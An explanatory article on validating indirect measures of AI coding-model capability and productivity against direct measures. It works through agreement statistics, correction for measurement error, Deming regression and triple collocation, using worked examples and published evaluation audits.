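# Checking indirect measurements of AI systems against independent direct measurement

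## Indirect and direct measures of an AI system

Companies that build AI models have to tell customers and regulators what the models can do. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the European Union's AI Act assigns general-purpose models to its "systemic risk" class based partly on their capabilities. As evidence of these capabilities, a developer can collect users' opinions of a model in an afternoon. Testing the model takes more work, because it has to attempt tasks under fixed conditions and someone has to grade the results.

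Good tests are hard to build, and they become less informative as models learn to pass them. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research work. The model had already passed most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Tests can also mislead. In the same month, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a standard coding test after its own audit found serious faults in it. A developer therefore cannot simply use test scores to correct the results of an opinion survey.

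### The terms

A software company might want to know how much faster its programmers finish a given set of tasks when they use a coding model, an AI model that writes and edits program code. That speed-up is the *target quantity*, the property of the AI system or of its use that the company wants to measure. An *indirect measure* estimates the target quantity from someone's report, a judgement or a proxy, as when the company asks its programmers how much time they save. A *direct measure* observes the target quantity or its immediate effects with fewer steps of inference, as when the company times similar tasks with and without the model. A *reference standard* is a measure treated as the truth in order to score another measure. If the company uses the timings to mark its programmers' answers right or wrong, the timings are the reference standard, whether or not they are accurate enough for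 that use.

Any single measurement x then has three parts:

x = t + b + e

Here t is the true value of the target quantity, b is bias and e is random error. *Bias* shifts a measure in one direction and does not average out. If programmers who enjoy a tool overrate its help, polling a thousand of them does not reduce the exaggeration. *Random error* changes from one measurement to the next, as when a model solves 61 of 100 tasks in one run and 58 in another under identical settings.

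*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error, or 1 − Var(e)/Var(x) across the models or people measured. A benchmark that puts ten models in the same order on every rerun has high reliability. *Validity* is how well a measure captures the target quantity, so a mathematics test has low validity for a model that has memorised the answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, states that systematic error reduces validity and random error reduces reliability.

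A bias that affects every result equally does not change the variance, so a measure can be perfectly reliable and still badly wrong, and repeating it will not reveal the error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks, which can reproduce the same score every time while covering too little of the ability they are meant to measure. Reliability is easier to check, but even that is often neglected. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

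When a system is evaluated with two measures, the relation between their errors also matters. Two measures have *independent errors* if their errors are uncorrelated once the target quantity is fixed. For instance, a programmer's enthusiasm and a faulty timer are unrelated sources of error, so an error from one doesn't help predict an error from the other. *Shared bias* is error common to both measures. Two coding tests drawn from the same public code will both overstate the ability of a model trained on that code, and their results will agree.

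The company also has to decide which gain it means. A *speed gain* is how much faster a person completes given tasks with AI, and a *value gain* is how much more valuable AI makes their work as a whole. METR asked 349 technical workers about both in early 2026, and the median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time. The speed gain on that task is large, but the value gain is small because the dashboard does little for the project. Both answers can be correct because they measure different things, even though either could be called "productivity".

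### Five ways to learn how much a coding model helps

Measures can be more or less direct. One way to compare them is to count the assumptions needed to infer the target quantity from what is observed.

A staff poll requires the most inference. Anthropic polled its own engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work and getting a 50% productivity boost. Such a poll measures what respondents believe about how their work compares with the same work done without the model, which they never saw. They typically misjudge how that work would have gone, generally in the tool's favour. In an early METR experiment, developers overestimated the effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

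Records of the work remove some of the guessing. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code, from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time people had actually spent at the keyboard, so only the second figure was observed. The characteristic error of this method comes from selection, because transcripts contain only the tasks that people chose to give to the AI. If someone codes for four hours at 4x and sits in meetings for another four at 1x, the speedup calculated from the transcripts is 4x, but the speedup over the whole working day is 2.5x. METR estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person, and treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the true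 gain.

Counts of code changes don't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But these counts measure the volume of code, and the typical error in using them is to treat volume as value.

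A note by Kwa (2026), published by METR although others there disagree with it, shows the assumptions needed to estimate the value of code from its volume. Kwa models research output as a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else a researcher does, with coding taking up a share β of working time before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else speeds up, total output rises by M^β, which is 2.83x for M = 8 and β = 0.5. Only the 8 comes from counting code, while β is a rough median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful because developers in METR's early-2025 data added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a central figure of 1.83, Kwa reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4. A version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code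 more than critical code then gives a gain of 1.84x to 2.08x.

Pull requests, which programmers use to submit code changes for review, have the same weakness. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers who adopted AI submitted 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many fixes, but the study had no independent record of what those changes accomplished. A manager interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) could not put a monetary value on any of his organisation's AI-generated code, which had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month.

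A benchmark measures a model's own work on a fixed set of tasks, graded the same way for every model. How direct the measurement is depends on the target quantity. A benchmark is about as direct as possible for measuring whether a model can repair a given bug unaided, but less direct for measuring how much the model helps a programmer, because no programmer takes part. Its typical error is that results transfer poorly to other settings. METR notes the common worry that benchmark results exceed what models manage in ordinary use, and that the tasks are often those that are easy to grade. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports the finding in its title from a field study, but it measured work done by merged pull requests, and that choice could partly explain the result.

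The timed randomized experiment needs the fewest assumptions. Developers list their tasks in advance, and researchers randomly decide whether they may use AI on each one, then compare the times. Both sides of the comparison come from real work, but missing developers and tasks can bias the result. In the second such experiment by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers said that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the tasks with the largest expected gain were never randomized. METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound. The most direct of the five measures also still relied partly on self-reports, because developers kept their own time records, which became unreliable when they ran several AI agents at once.

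### Four sources that people call self-report

Here, a *self-report* is a statement by a user, a developer's staff or the model itself about what the model does or can do. These three sources have different information and make different kinds of errors.

Users who report on their own productivity know their work well, but they have to imagine how it would have gone without the tool. A developer's staff who judge a model's capability have seen it succeed and fail on hard problems, but each of them has seen only a small part of its use. The results of surveying them also depend heavily on how many people answer and how the question is framed; METR (2026) raised both points against the 16-person survey. When a model states that it cannot carry out some task, or that it is 90% sure of an answer, that statement is itself a product of its training. Training that makes a model sound modest could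 change the statement without changing the ability.

The fourth source is a model that judges other work, such as the one that read METR's transcripts. This is an indirect measure because it reaches the target quantity through a judgement, but it is not a self-report, since the judge makes no claim about its own abilities. The judge typically lacks context. Anthropic, which had Claude estimate task times from 100,000 conversations, acknowledges that models lack information about users' expertise, workflows and constraints. A judge's estimate can also include some self-assessment. When Claude estimates how long a person would have needed for a task, the target quantity is human time, but the estimate may also depend on whether Claude did the task properly.

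### Why a capability test can err in either direction

A test can't settle every dispute among these sources, because its score depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, several attempts with a choice of the best, and a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through a task step by step. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, so a tester who skips them will get a score that is too low.

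*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) concludes that published scores mix a model's ability with the effect of its scaffold, which makes comparisons between models tested by different teams unreliable. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. Careful testers limit their claims accordingly. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one fairly simple scaffold and calls its results a conservative lower bound.

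Scores can also be too high, most obviously through contamination, when a model has seen the test's questions or answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found errors in both directions in a single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine the 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed.

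Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or verbatim details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of the software release that introduced it.

About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score roughly 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. A score in that range might come from a very strong model held back by bad tests or from a weaker one that remembered some answers, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

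### Scoring against a standard and comparing two fallible measures

Suppose that x is an indirect measure and y a direct one, each with its own bias and random error. Subtract one from the other:

x − y = (b_x − b_y) + (e_x − e_y)

The target quantity cancels out of the difference between x and y. Scoring x against y as a reference standard assumes that b_y and e_y are zero, so the whole difference counts as the error of x. Without that assumption, the difference shows only that the two measures have different errors, not which is further from the truth.

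METR's transcript study checked its AI judge against 34 human time estimates, which it labelled "ground truth". The judge's estimate was longer in most cases. If the human estimates are accurate, the judge overestimates. But METR also remarks that such estimates are difficult even for people with full context, and the same gap would appear if engineers underestimated how long the work would have taken them. The evidence against the judge comes from outside this comparison. For example, it tended to count a task as a success when the user had simply quit the session.

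OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, comes closer to a comparison without a standard. It examined SWE-Bench Pro, the 731-task benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, rather than adopting either figure as the truth, and withdrew its recommendation. The errors of the two reviews were not fully independent, because both examined only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Both would have missed any broken task among the other 445, and their agreement could not have revealed it.

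## How to quantify agreement between two measures

OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro each produced one total, so subtraction was enough to compare them. Most checks produce many pairs of values, such as an estimated and a measured time for every task, or a staff rating and a test score for every model. *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) describes what became the usual way to analyse such pairs when either measure may be wrong. Bland and Altman wrote for doctors deciding whether a new instrument could replace an established one.

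Suppose an engineer estimates how long five tasks take, and the company then times them. An error of one hour matters much more for a one-hour task than for a sixteen-hour one, so it makes sense to compare ratios. Logarithms turn ratios into differences. The table uses base 2, so an increase of 1 means the time doubles.

| Measured hours | Estimated hours | Log of measured time (y) | Log of estimate (x) | Difference (x − y) |
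|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.66 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

### Scatter plots and correlation

The analyst starts with a scatter plot, with measured time on the horizontal axis and the estimate on the vertical axis, and adds the line of equality, where every point would lie if the two measures always agreed. On the log scale, the five points form a straight line that is flatter than the line of equality and crosses it at four hours. A scatter plot also shows outliers and curves. It is less useful for judging the size of the disagreement, because the points all look close to the line when the values cover a wide range.

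Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = cov(x, y) / √(var(x) · var(y))

Here cov(x, y) is the covariance, the average product of the two measures' deviations from their means. The coefficient r is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept, so r = 1 for the log times in the table. The times in hours form a curve, and their r is 0.985.

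Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Hauke and Kossowski (2011), in *Comparison of values of Pearson's and Spearman's correlation coefficient*, describe it as a measure of monotone association, so it depends only on whether one quantity rises when the other does. The engineer put the tasks in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1 whether the times are in hours or logs. Rank correlation is useful to someone who only needs to know which of several models is best. But neither coefficient would have changed if the engineer had multiplied every estimate by a hundred.

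Bland and Altman showed that two measures can correlate strongly and still disagree, using two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. In 17 people the readings correlated at 0.94, but the two meters differed by up to 80 litres per minute on the same person, when most readings were between 350 and 650. The correlation also depended on who was in the sample. It fell to 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among those above, although the meters agreed no worse in either group than in the whole sample.

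The range of AI models in a sample also affects the correlation between two measures. Almost any two capability tests will correlate strongly across a sample that runs from small old models to the newest large ones. The correlation will usually be lower among the few best models, even if both tests are just as accurate for them. A significance test doesn't help, because it only tests whether the two measures are related at all. Bland and Altman point out that some relation is to be expected between any two methods built for the same purpose, so finding one says little about agreement.

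### Mean difference and limits of agreement

The mean difference is the average of x − y over all n pairs. It estimates the constant part of the bias between the two measures, with a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The mean log difference, the average of log x − log y, estimates proportional bias, such as one measure always being 20% higher than the other.

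For the five tasks, the mean log difference is 0 because the overestimates of short tasks cancel the underestimates of long ones. This result depends on which tasks the company timed. If it had timed only the three shortest, it would have concluded that the engineer overestimates by 41% on average. If it had timed only the three longest, it would have concluded that the engineer underestimates by 29% on average. The result also depends on the scale. In hours, the mean difference over all five tasks is −1.7, and most of that comes from the sixteen-hour task.

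Bland and Altman's *limits of agreement* describe how far apart the two measures are likely to be on a single case:

mean difference ± 1.96 s

If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between these limits. Bland and Altman round 1.96 to 2. In the example s is 0.79, so the limits are −1.58 and 1.58 on the log scale. These correspond to estimates between about one third of the measured time and three times the measured time. Estimates can therefore be wrong by a factor of two in the sample, with limits that allow a factor of three, even when the correlation is perfect and the mean difference is zero.

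Whether a factor of three is acceptable depends on the decision the estimate supports. Bland and Altman recommend deciding what is acceptable before collecting data. They would have accepted a difference of 10 litres per minute between their meters, since it would not change a patient's treatment. The limits of agreement were −79.7 and 75.5 litres per minute, around a mean difference of only −2.1.

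The logarithm is the only transformation they recommend, because its limits convert back to simple ratios. Mistakes are still easy to make. The article as first printed gave incorrect log limits for a heart-ultrasound example because, by their own account, they had become "hopelessly confused" between natural and base-10 logs. The correct base-10 limits were −0.098 and 0.106, which convert back to ratios of 0.80 and 1.27.

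Limits of agreement from a small sample are imprecise. The standard error of each limit is about √(3s²/n), so Bland and Altman's upper limit of 75.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 40.9 to 110.1. With five tasks and the spread in the table, the interval around the upper limit would run from 0.9 to 9.7 times the measured time. METR checked its AI judge against 34 human time estimates, and a sample of that size would have a margin of error of 0.6s, compared with 2.15s for five tasks.

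Wide limits also don't show which measure is causing the disagreement. If the established method gives a different answer each time, even a perfect new method will disagree with it. Bland and Altman therefore had each person use each meter twice. Based on the repeat readings, random error alone would produce differences between the meters with a standard deviation of about 25 litres per minute, but the observed standard deviation was 38.8. More than half of the variance in the differences must have another source, such as a meter that reads consistently high for some people and low for others. An engineer who always underestimates database work would produce the same pattern, and asking for each estimate twice would not remove it.

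Averaging repeated measurements makes the limits narrower, which can be misleading if people will later use single ones. A benchmark score might be the mean of several runs, for example, while a customer runs the model once. For two repeats by each method, Bland and Altman's correction is

s_single = √(s_D² + s₁²/4 + s₂²/4)

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the averages, and s₁ and s₂ are those of the differences between each method's own repeats. In the meter data it raises the figure from 33.2 to 37.7.

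### Differences that follow a trend

The limits are appropriate when the differences scatter around a constant mean. To check this, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of the two measures. For the five tasks, the plot is a straight line falling from 1 to −1, so each difference is entirely predictable from the average, and it is wrong to treat the differences as scatter, as the limits do.

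The estimates are *compressed*, meaning they cover a narrower range than the measured times. On the log scale, x = 1 + 0.5y, where x is the estimate and y is the measured time. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the measured time multiplies the estimate by only 1.41, so a sixteenfold range of measured times becomes a fourfold range of estimates. Claude's estimates of task times are also compressed.

The engineer's estimate is always twice the square root of the measured time, with both in hours. A 64-hour task would get an estimate of 16 hours, which is a quarter of the measured time and outside the limits. Limits calculated from short tasks can therefore fail on longer ones, even if the engineer's way of estimating stays the same.

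A better analysis models the differences as a trend. If D is the difference and A the average of the two log values, regression gives D = 1.33 − 0.67A with nothing left over. The analyst can then correct an estimate by squaring it and dividing by four, so that an estimate of 8 hours becomes 16. Real data would leave some scatter around the line, and the limits should then run parallel to it. If the scatter also grows or shrinks along the line, MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot*, a guide to statistical software, fits another regression to the absolute residuals, the distances of the points from the trend line. The limits then become

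b₀ + b₁A ± 2.46(c₀ + c₁A)

where b₀ and b₁ describe the trend and c₀ and c₁ the average absolute residual. The factor 2.46 converts an average absolute residual into 1.96 standard deviations.

The horizontal axis should show the average of the two measures rather than either one alone. Suppose the engineer's estimates have no bias at any task length, but the timer sometimes runs long or short. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include many that the timer overstated, so the estimates for them will look too low. A plot of the differences against measured time would then slope downwards even though the estimates are not compressed.

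Using the average does not remove this problem completely. The covariance of D and A equals (var(x) − var(y))/2, so a trend appears whenever one measure varies more than the other. Compression could cause this, but so could a large random error in one of the measures. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know how much random error each measure contains.

### How random error lowers a correlation

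The five tasks contain no random error, which is why their correlation reaches 1. Charles Spearman worked out the effect of such error in 1904, in the paper that, according to the Personality Project, a site on psychological measurement, also introduced the idea of reliability. If two measures have independent errors, the errors increase the variance of each but leave the covariance between them unchanged. In the formula for r, the denominator grows and the numerator does not. This is *attenuation*:

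r_observed = r_true × √(R_x · R_y)

Here R_x and R_y are the two reliabilities, and r_true is the correlation the measures would have without random error. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* includes the derivation and notes that collecting more observations does not remove the attenuation. A larger sample only estimates the attenuated correlation more precisely.

Suppose a staff poll and a benchmark rate the same set of models, with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Even if they measured exactly the same thing, the highest correlation to expect between them would be √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.60 is about 82% of that maximum, so it supports the poll more strongly than it may seem to.

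One way to estimate the reliabilities is to split each measure in half. For the benchmark, the analyst divides the tasks at random into two halves, calculates every model's score on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across models. For the poll, the analyst can divide the respondents instead and correlate the average ratings of the two groups. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the analyst adjusts the correlation between halves, r_h, with the Spearman–Brown formula, as described in TIBCO's *Reliability and Item Analysis Introductory Overview*:

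R = 2r_h / (1 + r_h)

If the halves of the benchmark correlate at 0.82, its reliability is 0.90. If the two groups of respondents correlate at 0.43, the poll's reliability is 0.60.

Different ways of splitting a test in half give different reliability estimates, so it is safer to average over many random splits. Comparing the first half with the second is riskier, for instance if the tasks get harder as they go along. The halves should also have separate sources of error. If ten tasks come from the same software project and the split scatters them across both halves, a model whose training happened to cover that project will do well on both, and the test will look more reliable than it is. Random error that affects a whole run, such as a server fault that slows every task, can be detected only by repeating the run.

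The analyst can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by √(R_x · R_y), where R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two measures. If the divisor is 0.73, an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.82. Spearman (1910) recalled that this correction met "much opposition" when it first appeared. He replied that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how efficiently people measured two things as on the things themselves.

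The correction can still mislead, especially in small samples. If the 0.60 comes from 20 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. After correction, the interval is 0.29 to 1.12, which includes impossible correlations above 1. The reliabilities are also uncertain, and underestimating them can make a mediocre measure look perfect. With a poll reliability of 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 1.00 instead of 0.82.

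Shared bias is a more serious problem because it violates the assumption of independent errors. If the errors themselves have a correlation r_e, the formula gains a second term:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_x · R_y) + r_e × √((1 − R_x)(1 − R_y))

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and r_e = 0.5, the second term adds 0.10. If the observed correlation is 0.60, the true correlation is then 0.68, but the usual correction gives 0.82. If the shared error is stable, as when memorised answers raise scores on both measures, it will appear in both split halves. The analyst will count it as reliable variation, and no correction for random error will remove it. Davey Smith and Phillips (1996), in *Inflation in epidemiology*, revisited Spearman's 1904 paper to examine how such corrections can go wrong in medical research.

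### Regression when both measures contain error

Random error also distorts the slope used to detect compression. Ordinary regression of the estimate x on the measured time y has the slope cov(x, y)/var(y), which assumes that y contains no error. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (Fontanari and Santos, 2026) shows that the expected slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the variable on the horizontal axis, here y. Error in the timings spreads the points sideways without changing their height, so the fitted line becomes flatter. Error in the estimates adds scatter but does not bias this slope.

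Suppose the engineer's estimates are not compressed, so the true slope is 1, and the reliability is 0.9 for the timings and 0.6 for the estimates. Regressing the estimates on the timings gives a slope of 0.9, which looks like mild compression. Regressing the timings on the estimates, using the same data, gives a slope of 0.6. The reciprocal of that slope is 1.67, which makes it look as if the engineer exaggerated the differences between tasks.

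The flattening is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. Fontanari and Santos describe a 1933 study in which Horace Secrist saw unusual businesses drift towards average results and concluded that this was a law of economics. The statistician Harold Hotelling showed that temporary noise explained the drift.

Even small measurement errors can distort a regression slope. *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis* (1979), by Cornbleet and Gochman, found significant errors in the slope once the standard deviation of the error in the horizontal variable exceeded 0.2 times the standard deviation of that variable's values. That threshold corresponds to a reliability of 0.96, which few staff polls are likely to reach.

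If the analyst knows the reliability of the timings, the simplest remedy is to divide the ordinary slope by it. *Deming regression* instead allows for error in both measures when it fits the line:

β = [var(x) − λ·var(y) + √((var(x) − λ·var(y))² + 4λ·cov(x, y)²)] / (2·cov(x, y))

The intercept is the mean of x minus β times the mean of y. A slope other than 1 indicates compression or stretching, and if the slope is 1, a nonzero intercept indicates a constant bias. The formula doesn't measure how far a single estimate is likely to be off, so the analyst still needs limits of agreement. It also assumes that the two measures have independent errors.

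The ratio λ is the error variance of x divided by the error variance of y, and the analyst has to supply it. If λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary regression of x on y. If λ is 1, the method minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line. Fontanari and Santos say that the true error variances are rarely known, so λ is often an educated guess or a convention.

One response is to try several values. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* had no repeat measurements from which to estimate λ, so it ran Deming regression with five assumed ratios and treated the results as a sensitivity analysis. The same approach works for a large set of tasks with the compression of the original example. Let the true slope be 0.5 and keep the reliabilities at 0.9 for the timings and 0.6 for the estimates. The correct λ is then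 1.5, and the assumed values give these slopes:

| Assumed λ | Deming slope |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.47 |

Every slope is well below 1, so the analyst can conclude without knowing λ that the estimates are compressed. The assumed value of λ matters more when the true slope is 1. With the same reliabilities, the correct λ would then be 6, and an analyst who assumed λ = 1 would get a slope of 1.32 and wrongly report that the estimates are stretched.

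*Geometric View of Measurement Errors* (2010) warns that the ratio of the observed variances, var(x)/var(y), is generally a poor estimate of λ, the ratio of the error variances. In the compressed example, the observed ratio is 0.375 while λ is 1.5, because compression makes the estimates vary less.

Repeated measurements give a better estimate of λ, and NCSS's *Deming Regression*, the manual of a statistics program, requires the user to supply either these or a known ratio. Bland and Altman's repeat readings, for example, imply an error variance 1.7 times as large for the small meter as for the large one. But repeats capture only the error that changes from one occasion to the next. An engineer who estimates the same task twice may remember the first answer, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The assumed λ will then be too low and the slope too high. The analyst will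 therefore understate the compression unless a third measure of the same tasks can be used to estimate the missing error.

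## Estimating each measure's error when neither is the truth

### Why two measures are not enough

Suppose a company has benchmark scores X and staff ratings Y for a large number of AI models. It wants to know how much error each measure contains, without assuming that either is right. The usual starting point is that both follow a straight line in the target quantity t:

X = α_X + β_X·t + e_X

Y = α_Y + β_Y·t + e_Y

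The constant α is a bias that affects every model equally, and a slope β below 1 means the measure compresses the differences between models. The error e is everything else, including both random error and stable errors that repeated measurements and split-half comparisons don't detect. For example, a benchmark's topics may happen to suit one developer's training data.

Ability has no natural unit, so the analyst can measure it on the benchmark's scale and set β_X to 1. That leaves four unknowns: the variance of t, the slope β_Y and the two error variances. The data supply only three numbers, var(X), var(Y) and cov(X, Y). If these are 1.25, 2 and 1, all of the following explanations fit exactly:

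| Explanation | var(t) | β_Y | Error variance of X | Error variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures contain error | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The benchmark is perfect | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The staff ratings are perfect | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value would fit an unlimited amount of data. None of the four unknowns here is identifiable. Rating more models would make the three observed numbers more precise, but every row of the table would still fit them.

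Frank Grubbs published a way around this in 1948. *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability* (O'Bryon, 1977) reproduces it for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, where it was applied to destructive testing, in which nobody can measure the same event twice. Grubbs assumed that both instruments have the same slope. The covariance then equals var(t), and subtracting it from each instrument's variance leaves that instrument's error variance. This gives the first row in the example.

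The assumption of equal slopes fails when one measure is compressed. In the earlier example of the engineer's five tasks, neither measure contained random error. On the log scale, the variances were 0.625 for the estimates and 2.5 for the timings, with a covariance of 1.25. Grubbs's method would give the perfect timer an error variance of 1.25 and the engineer −0.625, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. O'Bryon attributes negative variances to small samples, outliers and recording errors, but here the unequal slopes are the cause, so more data would not help.

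### A third measure

Now add users' ratings, Z. There are three variances and three covariances, so the data supply six numbers. There are also six unknowns: var(t), two slopes and three error variances. If the three errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the target, the covariances are

cov(X, Y) = β_X·β_Y·var(t)

cov(X, Z) = β_X·β_Z·var(t)

cov(Y, Z) = β_Y·β_Z·var(t)

Multiply the first two and divide by the third, and everything cancels except β_X²·var(t), the part of X's variance that comes from the target. The rest is error:

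var(e_X) = var(X) − cov(X, Y)·cov(X, Z) / cov(Y, Z)

Swapping the letters gives the formulas for Y and Z. Suppose the true variance is 1, all slopes are 1, and the error variances are 0.25 for the benchmark, 1.0 for the staff ratings and 0.5 for the users' ratings. The three variances are then 1.25, 2.0 and 1.5, and the covariance of each pair is 1. Subtracting 1 from each variance, as the formulas require, recovers the three error variances.

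Earth scientists call this method *triple collocation* because it needs three measurements of the same place at the same time. *Toward the true near-surface wind speed* (Stoffelen, 1998) introduced it to compare winds over the sea as measured by a satellite, buoys and a weather model. According to *Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014), the original aim was to remove the bias that measurement error causes in regression slopes. The ratio cov(Y, Z)/cov(X, Z) gives the slope of Y relative to X, and random error affects these covariances only by chance.

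With Deming regression, the analyst had to guess λ, the ratio of the two error variances. With a third measure of the engineer's tasks, such as a language model's estimates from the session transcripts, the analyst can calculate both the slope of 0.5 and the λ of 1.5, if the third measure's errors are independent of the errors in the other two.

McColl and colleagues also derived each measure's correlation with the unobserved target from the same six numbers. Its square is

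r(X, t)² = r(X, Y)·r(X, Z) / r(Y, Z)

For the benchmark this is 0.8, the share of its variance that comes from the target.

The method cannot estimate the constant biases. Three measures give three means, but the analyst would need to estimate four unknowns from them, the mean of t and three biases. If the benchmark, the staff and the users all overrate every model by the same amount, the method will still estimate the error variances correctly but will not detect the overrating. McColl and colleagues estimate the biases only by treating one instrument as perfectly calibrated, which makes that instrument a reference standard for bias.

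Small samples also make these error estimates imprecise. McColl and colleagues cite a recommended sample of about 500 and had at least 32,317 sets of wind measurements. In the example with three measures, if all values are normally distributed, the standard error of the benchmark's estimated error variance is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.04 with 500 cases and 0.20 with 25. Since the true value is 0.25, a negative estimate from 25 cases would not be surprising. A company can collect timings and estimates for 500 tasks, but it will struggle to find 500 models worth comparing.

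### When two of the three share an error

Independent errors are hard to guarantee. Staff and users may both give high ratings to a model that writes fluently or comes from an admired developer. Let the errors in Y and Z have a covariance of 0.5, and leave everything else in the example unchanged. The covariance between Y and Z rises from 1 to 1.5, and the formulas give these results:

| Measure | True error variance | Estimated error variance |
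|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (X) | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Staff ratings (Y) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Users' ratings (Z) | 0.5 | 0 |

The benchmark is the best measure but now looks the worst, and the users' ratings look perfect. The method treats whatever the measures have in common as the target, so it counts the errors shared by the two sets of ratings as part of the target and underrates the benchmark for lacking them. In either case, six unknowns fit six numbers exactly, so the analyst sees no misfit that would reveal the problem.

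If the analyst can estimate the shared error from another source, they can subtract it from cov(Y, Z) before applying the formulas. McColl and colleagues do this for wind, where the instruments cover areas of different sizes and part of their disagreement reflects real variation in the wind. Similarly, when staff and users judge a model on everyday work while the benchmark covers only short coding tasks, their judgments share real variation that the benchmark was not designed to measure.

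Without such an estimate, the analyst can try a range of values. Starting from the observed covariance of 1.5:

| Assumed shared covariance | Error of X | Error of Y | Error of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The shared covariance cannot exceed 0.7, because the benchmark's error variance would then be negative. The benchmark has the largest error only if the shared covariance is below about 0.06, and the smallest if it is above about 0.37. An analyst with good reason to think that staff and users share a lot of error could therefore still defend the benchmark, but could not settle the question from the data alone.

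A fourth measure provides a check. Four measures have ten variances and covariances but only eight unknowns, and the two spare numbers make it possible to test the assumptions. If all the errors are independent, these three products are equal:

cov(X, Y)·cov(Z, W) = cov(X, Z)·cov(Y, W) = cov(X, W)·cov(Y, Z)

Let W be a second benchmark with a slope of 1 and independent errors. The products are 1, 1 and 1.5, and this mismatch means that an assumption fails. The same mismatch would appear if the two benchmarks, rather than the ratings, shared an error. But if the analyst has reason to think the ratings share the error, X, Y and W alone give the correct error variance of 0.25 for the first benchmark. Vogelzang and Stoffelen's *Quadruple collocation analysis of in-situ, scatterometer, and NWP winds* extends the method to any number of instruments and includes covariances between their errors.

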